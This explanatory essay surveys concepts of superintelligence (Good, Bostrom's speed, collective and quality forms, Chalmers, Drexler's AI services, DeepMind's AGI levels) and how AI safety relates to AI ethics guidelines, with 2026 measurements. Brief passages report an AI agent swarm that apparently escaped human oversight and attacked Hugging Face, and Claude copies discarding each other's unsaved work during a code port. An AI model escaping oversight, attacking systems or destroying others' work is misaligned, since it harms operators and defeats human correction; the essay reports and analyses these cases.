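# Forms of superintelligence, and how long-term AI safety concerns relate to AI ethics guidelines

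## What do superintelligence, AI safety and AI ethics guidelines mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Since the 1960s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued about whether machines could reach that level, and whether anyone could control them if they did. A research community called AI safety formed around the problem of control. A separate community, AI ethics, works mostly on systems that companies and governments already use, and on harms such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Governments, firms and other bodies have published many AI ethics guidelines, which set out principles for building and using AI. Several of these terms also have everyday meanings, and not all authors define them the same way.

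### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Most discussion of superintelligence goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965) by Irving John Good, a statistician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any that people could, and therefore one better than itself, since people designed it. Its successor could repeat the step, and Good called the resulting runaway an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".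 Much of the later work on AI safety is about that condition. Good opens the article by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he expected to see one by 2000.

### Bostrom's definition

The usual definition of superintelligence today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that outclassed every physicist but had no grasp of people would not qualify. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), makes this clear by requiring an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in nearly all fields, and it names social skills and general wisdom alongside scientific creativity. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They do things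 that no individual can do, but he did not count them as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would be made of and how it would outdo us. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It might think faster, combine many minds or think better, the three forms he later distinguishes in the book. He also took no position on whether it would be conscious. He granted that the answer might matter greatly for some moral questions, but his subject was how a superintelligence could come about and what it would then do to the world. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made a similar choice in *The Singularity* and measured intelligence by behaviour alone. He argued that a system that produces apparently superintelligent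 outputs will transform the world whether or not it has any inner life.

Goals are open as well, which is more contentious. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). If he is right, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it will be kind, or even that it will want anything we would recognise as worthwhile. The philosophers Müller and Cannon have objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to work out that killing people for a trivial aim is wrong. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) answers that they confuse facts with values, since a machine could know what people call wrong and still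 not care. That seems a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence to guarantee good conduct, but it does not show that machines will actually have bad goals, which depends on how people build them.

### Chess programs, AGI and superintelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to refer to general ability unless the field is specified. He gives the chess program Deep Fritz as an example that does not qualify, because it is clever only within chess. He does allow the word for a single field if the speaker names that field. An "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human engineers but might be hopeless at everything else.

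Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence. The term usually means AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Bostrom describes such machines as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Definitions differ widely, however. In some surveys, AI researchers were asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which would already surpass humans at all of those tasks. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore be using different definitions.

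Chalmers gives a clearer ladder. His "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human being, his "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human being, and his "AI++", which is superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human being as that person is beyond a mouse. He then restates the case for an intelligence explosion in three premises:

- There will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
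- AI will lead to AI+ soon after, which he takes to mean within decades.
- AI+ will lead to AI++, again within decades.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The qualification matters because Good's reasoning is about what machines could do, and people might decide not to let them do it.

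Good's reasoning mainly supports the last step of the argument, from AI+ to AI++. It doesn't support the first step, which Chalmers argues for separately on the grounds that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would be AI. The whole argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, which Chalmers adopts as a simplification and admits that others may reject. Häggström finds this difficult when he compares himself with GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. He is smarter in some respects and GPT-4 is smarter in others, and it is far from obvious how to weigh these respects against each other. Bostrom's criterion of "virtually all domains" partly avoids this problem, because the weights hardly matter when one side is ahead nearly everywhere.

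The predicted dates have a poor record. Good's predicted year passed without the machine he expected, and Bostrom observed that the expected arrival of human-level machines had receded by about one year per year since the 1940s. He added, correctly, that past overprediction does not make such machines impossible. The failed predictions are still a reason to distrust any date given with confidence, including one far in the future.

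### AI safety and AI ethics

The AI safety community consists of researchers who began with the risks of very capable AI. Much of their work is on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers or users intend, or ought to intend. They worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off a system. At the extreme, they worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström reduces the case for concern to two claims. The capability claim is that people can build, in the not too distant future, machines vastly better than us at whatever it takes to seize power. The motivation claim is that, unless we take care, such machines may develop goals that they put ahead of human welfare. Neither claim requires a robot body, since a system that can only produce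 text could still act through the people it persuades or deceives.

The AI ethics community consists of researchers who concentrate on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use. Their topics, according to Häggström, include bias, faked video, privacy, intellectual property and the energy that AI systems consume. He thinks the AI ethics and AI safety communities differ mostly in emphasis, since both study how AI affects society and how to make it turn out well. He acknowledges that, although he has tried to work in both fields, his heart and his research are mostly in AI safety.

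Outsiders have trouble distinguishing "AI ethics" from "AI safety", and some insiders have too. Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said in November 2022 that only months earlier he had thought the two terms were more or less synonymous. Both terms also have broader meanings, which add to the confusion. For example, an engineer who checks that a driverless car brakes in time is working on AI safety in the ordinary sense, but may never have thought about superintelligence.

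"Ethics" is an even broader term. Philosophers treat the ethics of AI as an entire subject, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers privacy, manipulation, bias, employment, the moral standing of machines and superintelligence. In this sense, the safety community's central worry is one topic within AI ethics. The entry also defines an ethical problem narrowly, as one where we do not readily know what the right thing to do is. Killing by a machine is therefore not in itself an ethical problem, but whether such killing is ever permissible is. By this test, much of what both communities do, such as finding out how to make a system less biased or easier to stop, is engineering or politics.

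### AI ethics guidelines

An AI ethics guideline is a published document in which an organisation states principles for developing and using AI. Governments, parliaments, firms, professional bodies and campaign groups all write these documents. In a well-known example from 2019, an expert group produced guidelines for "trustworthy AI" for the European Union. The group held that AI should be lawful, ethical and technically robust, and it drew seven requirements from this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. The first is human oversight, which means that people can understand, supervise, correct and stop a system. The other six are that a system should be technically sound, protect privacy and manage data properly, be open to inspection, treat people fairly, serve well-being, and have someone who answers for what it does.

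Most guidelines have no legal force. Even a law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is hard to use against a digital product. The person bringing a claim must identify the responsible company, prove what it did, perhaps prove intent, find a court that accepts the case and then get the court to enforce its decision. If a firm violates its own published principles, the person affected usually cannot even begin this process, because a principle by itself creates no legal claim.

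Critics therefore suspect many guidelines of being "ethics washing", talk that protects an organisation's image without changing what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this tendency to businesses, armed forces and some public administrations, and adds that binding rules would threaten existing business models. This judgement dates from around 2020, when very little actual policy existed, and it concerns motives, which are hard to establish from outside. A guideline can still have effects if a firm writes it into its internal procedures, or if a legislature later borrows from it. The entry also raises the possibility of a code of ethics for AI engineers, like those for doctors. Its force would depend on whether a professional body could discipline people who broke it.

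### Near-term and long-term

Writers on both sides commonly call the issues that present systems raise "near-term" and those that much more capable systems would raise "long-term". These labels are disputed. Häggström, for example, would drop them because many specialists now expect the decisive advances within years.

Calling AI safety concerns "long-term" should not suggest that they are remote. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

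Those agents escaped human oversight, which the European group had listed as its first requirement seven years earlier, with much more ordinary systems in mind. This could be evidence that the guidelines already emphasized what matters most, or that naming a requirement does little to secure it once a system is capable enough to get around its supervisors. A rule that a clerk must be able to overrule a program that scores loan applications assumes that the clerk can follow what the program is doing and that the program will not work to prevent the correction. A superintelligence might satisfy neither assumption, so it is unclear whether what we ask of present systems prepares us for much more capable ones.

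## What are Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence?

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and grants that one could divide the concept in other ways. The three forms differ in what makes a system capable. He uses separate labels (oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools) for how people would use such a system.

### Speed superintelligence

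For Bostrom, a speed superintelligence has all the abilities of a human intellect but works "much faster". He has in mind a speedup of several orders of magnitude, so a mind that ran at twice our speed would not qualify. He does not mean "all" strictly. A very fast system that could do everything a human can except dance a mazurka would still count, because he is interested in abilities that matter economically or strategically. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a weaker definition that mentions only what a typical human mind can do, so a system might meet it without ever matching the best physicists at physics.

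The simplest example is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Such an emulation is a computer model that copies a brain closely enough to think as the brain does. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a workable emulation would need at least a wiring diagram of the neurons and a model of their activity, of certain other cells and hormones, and of how the wiring changes with use. No existing model has all of these. Scientists have basic models that include every neuron of a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly, but only models of brain regions for the mouse.

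Bostrom expects large speedups because electronic parts are much faster than biological ones. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second, at least 2.5 million times as fast. Slow signals also limit how large a brain can be. If any two parts of it must exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds each way and can cover at most 0.6 metres, so the brain must fit inside a sphere of that diameter, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system under the same time limit could be the size of a dwarf planet.

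A computer wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than we do. A brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at once, and a machine that emulated it would have to do the work of all of them, probably with many operations for each firing. With too few processors, an emulation could run slower than the brain itself. Bostrom claims only that physics permits a speedup of at least a million times, not that engineers will achieve it.

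At 10,000 times human speed, a four-year doctorate (about 35,000 hours) would take 3.5 hours. At a million times, a mind could do about 900 years of thinking in an eight-hour working day. In an endnote, Bostrom wonders whether a human-like mind could work for that long without going mad or getting into a rut, and notes that its memory might fill up.

A faster mind experiences waits as longer by the same factor. If a person takes ten minutes to answer a question, a mind running at 10,000 times our speed waits 100,000 subjective minutes, or about 69 days. A teacup dropped from one metre lands after 0.45 seconds, which such a mind would experience as an hour and a quarter, though Bostrom puts it at several hours. He therefore expects fast minds to prefer digital work and one another's company, or to act through very small machines, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. Even light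 would seem slow to a mind with a millionfold speedup. A signal takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which such a mind would experience as about 18 hours, roughly as long as the journey takes us by jet.

The doctorate calculation assumes that no part of a doctorate has to wait for the outside world. Suppose 5% of the four years goes to work that faster thinking can't speed up, such as growing cells or interviewing people. That work still takes 73 days, so the whole doctorate takes about two and a half months. This is about 20 times faster than four years, and an even faster mind would barely improve on it.

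### Collective superintelligence

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". In 1998 Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. In the book he treats firms, academic fields and even humanity as a whole as collective intelligences, but a collective superintelligence would have to perform far better than any of them. Neither a 50% increase in the world's population nor a better format for conferences would be enough. "Current" here means the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and Bostrom thinks present-day humanity comes close to qualifying by the standards of that time.

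He also warns that the definition does not imply wisdom. An organisation could invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business, yet still fail to take precautions against its own destruction.

Collectives do best on problems that people can break into parts, solve in parallel and check separately. Different engineers can design different components of a space shuttle, and different staff can run different hamburger restaurants. The limit on this has a simple formula, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose that one worker takes one unit of time to finish a task, and that a fraction p of the task can be divided among N workers. The divisible part then takes p/N. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

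S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p = 0.95 and N = 1,000, the new time is 0.05 + 0.00095 = 0.05095 of the original, so a thousand workers are only 19.6 times as fast as one.

| Workers (N) | Speedup if 95% of the task divides | Speedup if 99% divides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| 30,000 | 20.0 | 99.7 |

A single mind running 1,000 times faster would also speed up the indivisible 5%, and would finish 1,000 times sooner if it never had to wait for anything outside itself. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit faster than one. The post concludes that a comparable fast mind can do at least as well as a collective on almost anything.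 The possible exception is work that benefits from people who know different things, although one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

Amdahl's formula leaves out the time that members of a collective spend talking to each other, so in that respect it overstates what the collective can do. It also describes a task of fixed size, whereas a larger workforce usually takes on more tasks, so it misses part of the benefit of adding members. For example, a million mathematicians could work on a million proofs at once, even though they could not finish one long proof a million times faster.

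Bostrom's example of a loosely integrated collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist like Newton or Einstein is born once for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time, and new ideas would arrive very quickly.

Whether they would is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported counting significant advances on four different lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about the same factor, so total output had hardly changed. This reader blamed organisation, because scientists cannot read or even notice most of what other scientists produce. Another commenter, who did experiments on graphene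 (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought that the easy discoveries had been made first. The experiment that won a Nobel Prize was fairly simple, but within years a publishable one had become "insanely hard". The lists cannot settle the matter, because a list of great advances has limited room, however many advances were made. Both explanations give us reason to doubt that MegaEarth's progress would be anything like proportional to its population.

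Digital minds could avoid some of these problems. A program can be copied exactly, and the copies can share a goal more fully than any large group of people has. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool their memories every hour, so that each knows what the others have learned. A collective integrated tightly enough would become a single large mind, and might be a quality superintelligence.

### Quality superintelligence

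A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom concedes that this idea is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range. He clarifies it by looking at minds below that level.

Bostrom notes that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do, yet they lack complex language, make few or no tools, and plan ahead very little. Group size doesn't explain the difference either, since ants live in large, well-ordered societies, while a small, isolated band of hunter-gatherers still has language and foresight. He concludes that much of human achievement depends on specific features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would then be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. The hunter-gatherer example is weaker evidence than it looks,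 as he partly admits in an endnote, because a small band may have inherited its language and tools from a much larger population.

He then considers people who lack one particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but is normal in most other respects. Some autistic people have great difficulty with social reasoning but not with other kinds of reasoning. Evidently these abilities need specialised brain circuits as well as general processing power. If some people lack a circuit that most of us have, there may also be useful circuits that all of us lack, and a mind with no more computing power than ours could have them. Bostrom thinks that a new talent as valuable as language would make us superintelligent.

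The argument gives good reason to think that intelligence has components that more speed or more minds will not supply. It gives less reason to think that humans still lack something as important as language. Language might be a threshold that a species crosses only once, after which people could reach everything else through writing, instruments and patience, though more slowly than a better mind would. The evidence from animals and from human cognitive deficits fits this possibility just as well.

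### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the forms by their direct and indirect reach. A system's direct reach is what it can do as it stands. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after developing new technology, such as another kind of mind. He claims that all three forms have equal indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others.

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach because each could develop the others, since building a mind is a research problem. A speed superintelligence could spend thousands of subjective years on the theory of intelligence, and a collective superintelligence could give every promising approach to a separate team. A quality superintelligence might see a better design directly, then copy it and run it on faster chips. By the same reasoning, present-day humanity has equal indirect reach too, provided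 that we can ever build a superintelligence of any form. However, Bostrom expects any of the three to create the others sooner than we could create the first one.

This argument may have a gap. Bostrom says that a loosely integrated collective might be unable to solve some problems without first increasing its own intelligence, and designing a quality superintelligence could be one of them. The best answer is probably that nobody has to understand a mind to produce it. Evolution produced ours from simpler ones by trial and error, and a collective could do the same on purpose, given enough time.

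The three forms can't be definitively ranked by direct reach, because much depends on how fast a speed superintelligence is and how good a quality superintelligence is. Other things being equal, speed helps most with long chains of steps that depend on each other, and a collective does best when the work can be divided or needs many kinds of skill. Bostrom thinks that quality superintelligence would "in some vague sense" be the most capable. For example, an office building full of hack writers might never have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. Problems that only a better mind can solve would tend to have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone can check. Bostrom suggests that some kinds of art, strategy and science may be like this, and speculates that philosophy makes such slow progress because our brains are unsuited to it.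 He can't be more specific, and allows that we may be unable even to describe such problems.

### Is quality anything more than speed?

A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time can carry out any computation that a computer can. This follows from the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a very simple step-by-step machine can compute anything computable. So if a quality superintelligence is a computer program, that person could run it by hand and get all of its answers. The superintelligence would seem to be better than the person only in being faster.

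Bostrom replies that what matters is what a system can do with finite memory and in reasonable time, not formal equivalence. Someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to execute the steps of such a machine, but presumably could not come up with general relativity. If the program takes 10^15 steps to produce one second of thought, a clerk who does one step per second needs about 32 million years to reproduce that second.

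That answer is incomplete, though, because a clerk with a millionfold speedup would need only 32 years. A better reply is that the clerk is following a program that the clerk could not have written, and speed helps much less in finding such a program. Each extra binary digit in a program's length doubles the number of possible programs, so a millionfold speedup extends a blind search by only about 20 digits. A sensible mind would not search blindly, but knowing where to look is a large part of what we mean by being clever, and a faster clock does not supply it. The distinction between speed and quality holds up in practice, although the boundary is not sharp. Bostrom himself says that the two blur together in AI systems that are not modelled on the brain.

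*Superintelligence 5* raises a similar doubt about the collective form. A baker can improve by baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones. Adding minds looks like a means to such improvements rather than another way of being intelligent. This seems right conceptually, but the collective form is still worth distinguishing because it has its own ways of failing, such as members misunderstanding one another, duplicating work or pursuing different goals.

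### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom never settles what intelligence is. By the critic's count he uses the word in three senses:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do;
- a quantity that one can measure on a single scale;
- skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end.

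The critic thinks the book's main argument works only by switching between them. Runaway self-improvement requires a single quantity that feeds its own growth. A machine that excels at science, hacking and persuasion needs the full range of human abilities. Absurd goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips, are plausible only in a narrow planner, because a mind with every human ability would also reflect on its goals and surely give up one like that.

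The best defence of Bostrom uses intelligence in the broad sense, as his definition does. A mind with all human abilities can also plan. It does not need a single scale of intelligence to improve itself, because, as a commenter on the post says, it could work on several abilities at once. Bostrom says in an endnote that he drew intelligence as one line only to keep a diagram simple. The same commenter points out that many people in history with literary gifts, social skills and a talent for moral philosophy had terrible goals. However, this defence does not show that self-improvement would be fast. Improving many separate abilities in the right balance could be slow, and the critic is right that an equation with one variable cannot rule this out.

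This objection applies less to the three forms than to the book's larger argument. We can measure speed in hours, and we can compare what a collective achieves with what its members achieve alone. Quality is harder to measure because it has no unit, and nobody knows what it would mean for one mind to be ten times better than another in quality. But we don't need a unit to say that people are smarter than chimpanzees, and Bostrom's definition requires only a gap of that size.

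### Measurements from 2026

Current AI systems show some of each form, usually mixed together. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, was translated into the programming language Rust. Sumner, who created Bun, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, which makes the port about 33 times faster. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. The port does work, though, and Willison (2026) concluded that it was already running on millions of devices after finding 563 Rust source file names inside the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer.

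The gain came from both speed and numbers. At one stage 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or some 20 lines each if all of them were writing. They also had the coordination problems of a collective. About two minutes into the first full run, copies that shared the same files began hiding and discarding each other's unsaved work, until Sumner had the commands that did this forbidden. A 33-fold gain is well short of several orders of magnitude, and the task was unusually favourable because the old code specified exactly what the new code should do and a test suite with a million assertions showed where it did not. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days monitoring and correcting the process. A speed superintelligence would have to be much faster than people at everything they can do, including work that comes without a test suite.

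An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is a purer case of a collective. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety research, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings in a common forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap in the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. However, the agents worked a total of 800 hours, compared with perhaps 80 for two people working a normal week, so the result does not show that the agents achieved more per hour than the people did.

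Adding more agents runs into Amdahl's limit. OpenAI reports that its researchers often have several coding agents working at once, but people still direct the research. At Anthropic, The Decoder reports, human code review is now the bottleneck. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If half of a researcher's job became eight times faster and the rest stayed the same, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses other economic models and estimates that a researcher's total output has more than doubled, if each line of code is worth as much as before, though he says colleagues disagree. Either figure would be a large gain for a company, but a collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform every existing organisation across many general domains.

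The nearest measurement of quality comes from mathematics. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its model Astra, which Quanta Magazine says included solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many of the mathematicians who commented saw an abrupt change in what AI could do. Astra's proofs came with certificates from Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem or whether the result is important. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the next day that none of the ten advances had yet been peer reviewed. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, did not disclose how many.

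*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark released a month later, reports failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open, for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems then tried to prove or disprove each of them in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. By late October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark.

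Solving two open problems that a specialist picked for their difficulty is a real achievement, and few mathematicians would have expected it a year earlier. The result still falls far short of quality superintelligence, partly because mathematics is a single field. People may also have been able to solve these problems, even though nobody had, and they can follow the proofs. In addition, a proof in Lean consists entirely of steps that a machine can check one at a time, whereas Bostrom expected that most problems only a better mind could solve would lack such steps.

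## How else has superintelligence been classified?

Bostrom's three forms describe what makes a system capable. Other authors classify superintelligence by what it may do without permission, how its parts work together, how far ahead of people it is, or whom it is supposed to serve. Politicians have also started using the word, and in one official text it just means "AI".

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

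In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts systems by what people let them do. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range goals in the world. A tool is more like ordinary software, with no goals of its own.

If a hospital wanted fewer infections, an oracle would explain how to reduce them and leave the staff to act. A genie told to clean up one ward would do so and stop. A sovereign with a mandate to keep patients healthy might decide by itself to rebuild the ward or campaign for a new law. A tool would calculate the infection rate for any plan a doctor typed in.

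Bostrom doubts that these differences are fundamental. A user could get much of what a genie offers by asking an oracle for step-by-step instructions and following them. A useful genie would need to understand what its user meant as well as the literal command, so its makers would face much the same problem of conveying human wishes as the makers of a sovereign. He concludes that oracles, genies and sovereigns would ultimately provide similar capabilities, and that the choice between them is about how to keep control.

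He also doubts that a tool would be safe merely because it has no goals of its own. Software that searches for solutions can find ones that nobody expected. In an experiment he describes, an evolutionary search program had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, without a capacitor, which seemed indispensable. The program succeeded by turning the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A much stronger search with access to more of the world could produce plans whose side effects matter far more.

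The four roles do not describe how capable a system is. A pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic, so a system can be an oracle or a sovereign without being superintelligent.

### Drexler's AI services

Bostrom's roles all assume a single system that somebody puts to use. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that superhuman ability is more likely to come from many separate services. Drexler (2019) calls this model "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence*. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In Drexler's example, a superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate a text and would then be finished.

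Drexler argues that such services could improve because AI, if it advances far enough, will automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that no machine redesigns itself. Instead, the improvement happens across an industry in which some systems build and test others. Because the argument assumes that AI will eventually automate everything, it identifies where the feedback would occur but doesn't show that it will. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

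"Comprehensive" replaces "general" in "artificial general intelligence". No single service has to do everything, because some services develop new ones. If no existing service meets a client's need, these development services interpret the request, suggest designs, and build and test a system. They can build agents too, but Drexler sees little reason to build one that rewrites itself without limit. It would be harder to build than the services, and anyone able to build it could already get the same work from them.

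This idea overlaps with collective superintelligence. A large enough set of services would meet Bostrom's definition if its joint performance were high enough and one counted the services as intellects. But the two ideas differ in three important ways.

- **Members.** A collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects, none of which has to be remarkable. Drexler's services need not resemble minds, and each may be superhuman at its own task.
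- **Goals.** Bostrom imagines digital copies that share a goal and might merge into one large mind. Drexler denies that a system of many agents is equivalent to a single agent. For example, a service that drafts contracts for two rival firms serves two clients who want opposite things, and the service industry as a whole wants neither.
- **Generality.** Bostrom asks how well the collective performs across many very general domains. Drexler also counts the ability to develop what is missing. In Bostrom's terms, Drexler's system could have a modest direct reach and still count as general because of its indirect reach.

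The last difference matters most in practice. A client will hardly notice if a new service takes an afternoon to develop, but if it takes five years, the system is general mostly in theory. Drexler's model has no threshold for either the delay or the level of performance, so it cannot be used to determine when a growing set of services becomes superintelligent.

It may also underestimate the demand for agents. Some people would rather hand over a whole business than commission each piece of work, depending on what they are trying to do. Part of the account is also out of date. Drexler emphasised focused systems that developers build for particular tasks, but one large language model can now translate, write programs and draft contracts. Firms still sell such models as many specialised products, so the idea of specialised services has held up better than the idea of a separate system behind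 each one.

### General ability in a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define AGI as a system capable of any task that humans can routinely perform, and argue that this level of ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call such a network "patchwork AGI".

Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent has another agent find market news and company filings. An agent that specialises in documents extracts the revenue and income figures, an agent that can run code analyses the trends, and the coordinator writes the summary. None of the agents could have produced the report alone. If no agent has the right skill, the network might break the task into smaller parts or restate it in a form its agents can handle.

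The economic argument is that a top model costs too much for most jobs, so firms will buy cheaper specialists and connect them. Common protocols make this less expensive by letting agents from different makers find and use one another. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better coordinator. It might go unnoticed, because a network spread across many firms has no release date before which a developer could test it, as there is with a single model. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the hypothesis, adds that checking every agent separately does not establish that the system they form is safe.

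Tomašev and colleagues suggest identifying a patchwork AGI by looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Ordinary companies already solve tasks that no member could solve alone, so the test depends mainly on breadth, and Tomašev and colleagues do not specify how much is enough. They say a network that hired people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, could still qualify in a weaker sense, as long as the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

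This is a hypothesis about which route will reach AGI first, and a single model could get there before any network does. AGI is also a lower level than superintelligence. Even if adding specialists to a network reached the human level, adding more might not lead far beyond it.

### AI+, AI++ and the levels of AGI

Chalmers classifies systems only by how far their intelligence exceeds ours, regardless of their parts or roles. He calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Only AI++ counts as superintelligence, and it must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The comparison is vivid, but applying it requires a way to compare two very large gaps between very different minds.

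Chalmers offers a way around part of this problem. His argument needs only some capacity, G, such that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. If each generation of machines had 10% more G than the one before, the twenty-fifth successor would have nearly eleven times as much as the first machine. We would then need evidence to tell whether G goes along with the abilities we care about, such as scientific skill. An elevenfold increase in G might bring an enormous change in scientific skill or a fairly small one.

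*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a measure that is easier to apply, a grid of performance and generality. In the definitions quoted by *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

| Level | Name | Performance |
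|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A narrow system needs to meet the standard only in its own field, so the Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system must meet it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues call a general system at Level 5 "artificial superintelligence". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that, by this standard, AI systems of around 2024 had reached only the Emerging level of AGI.

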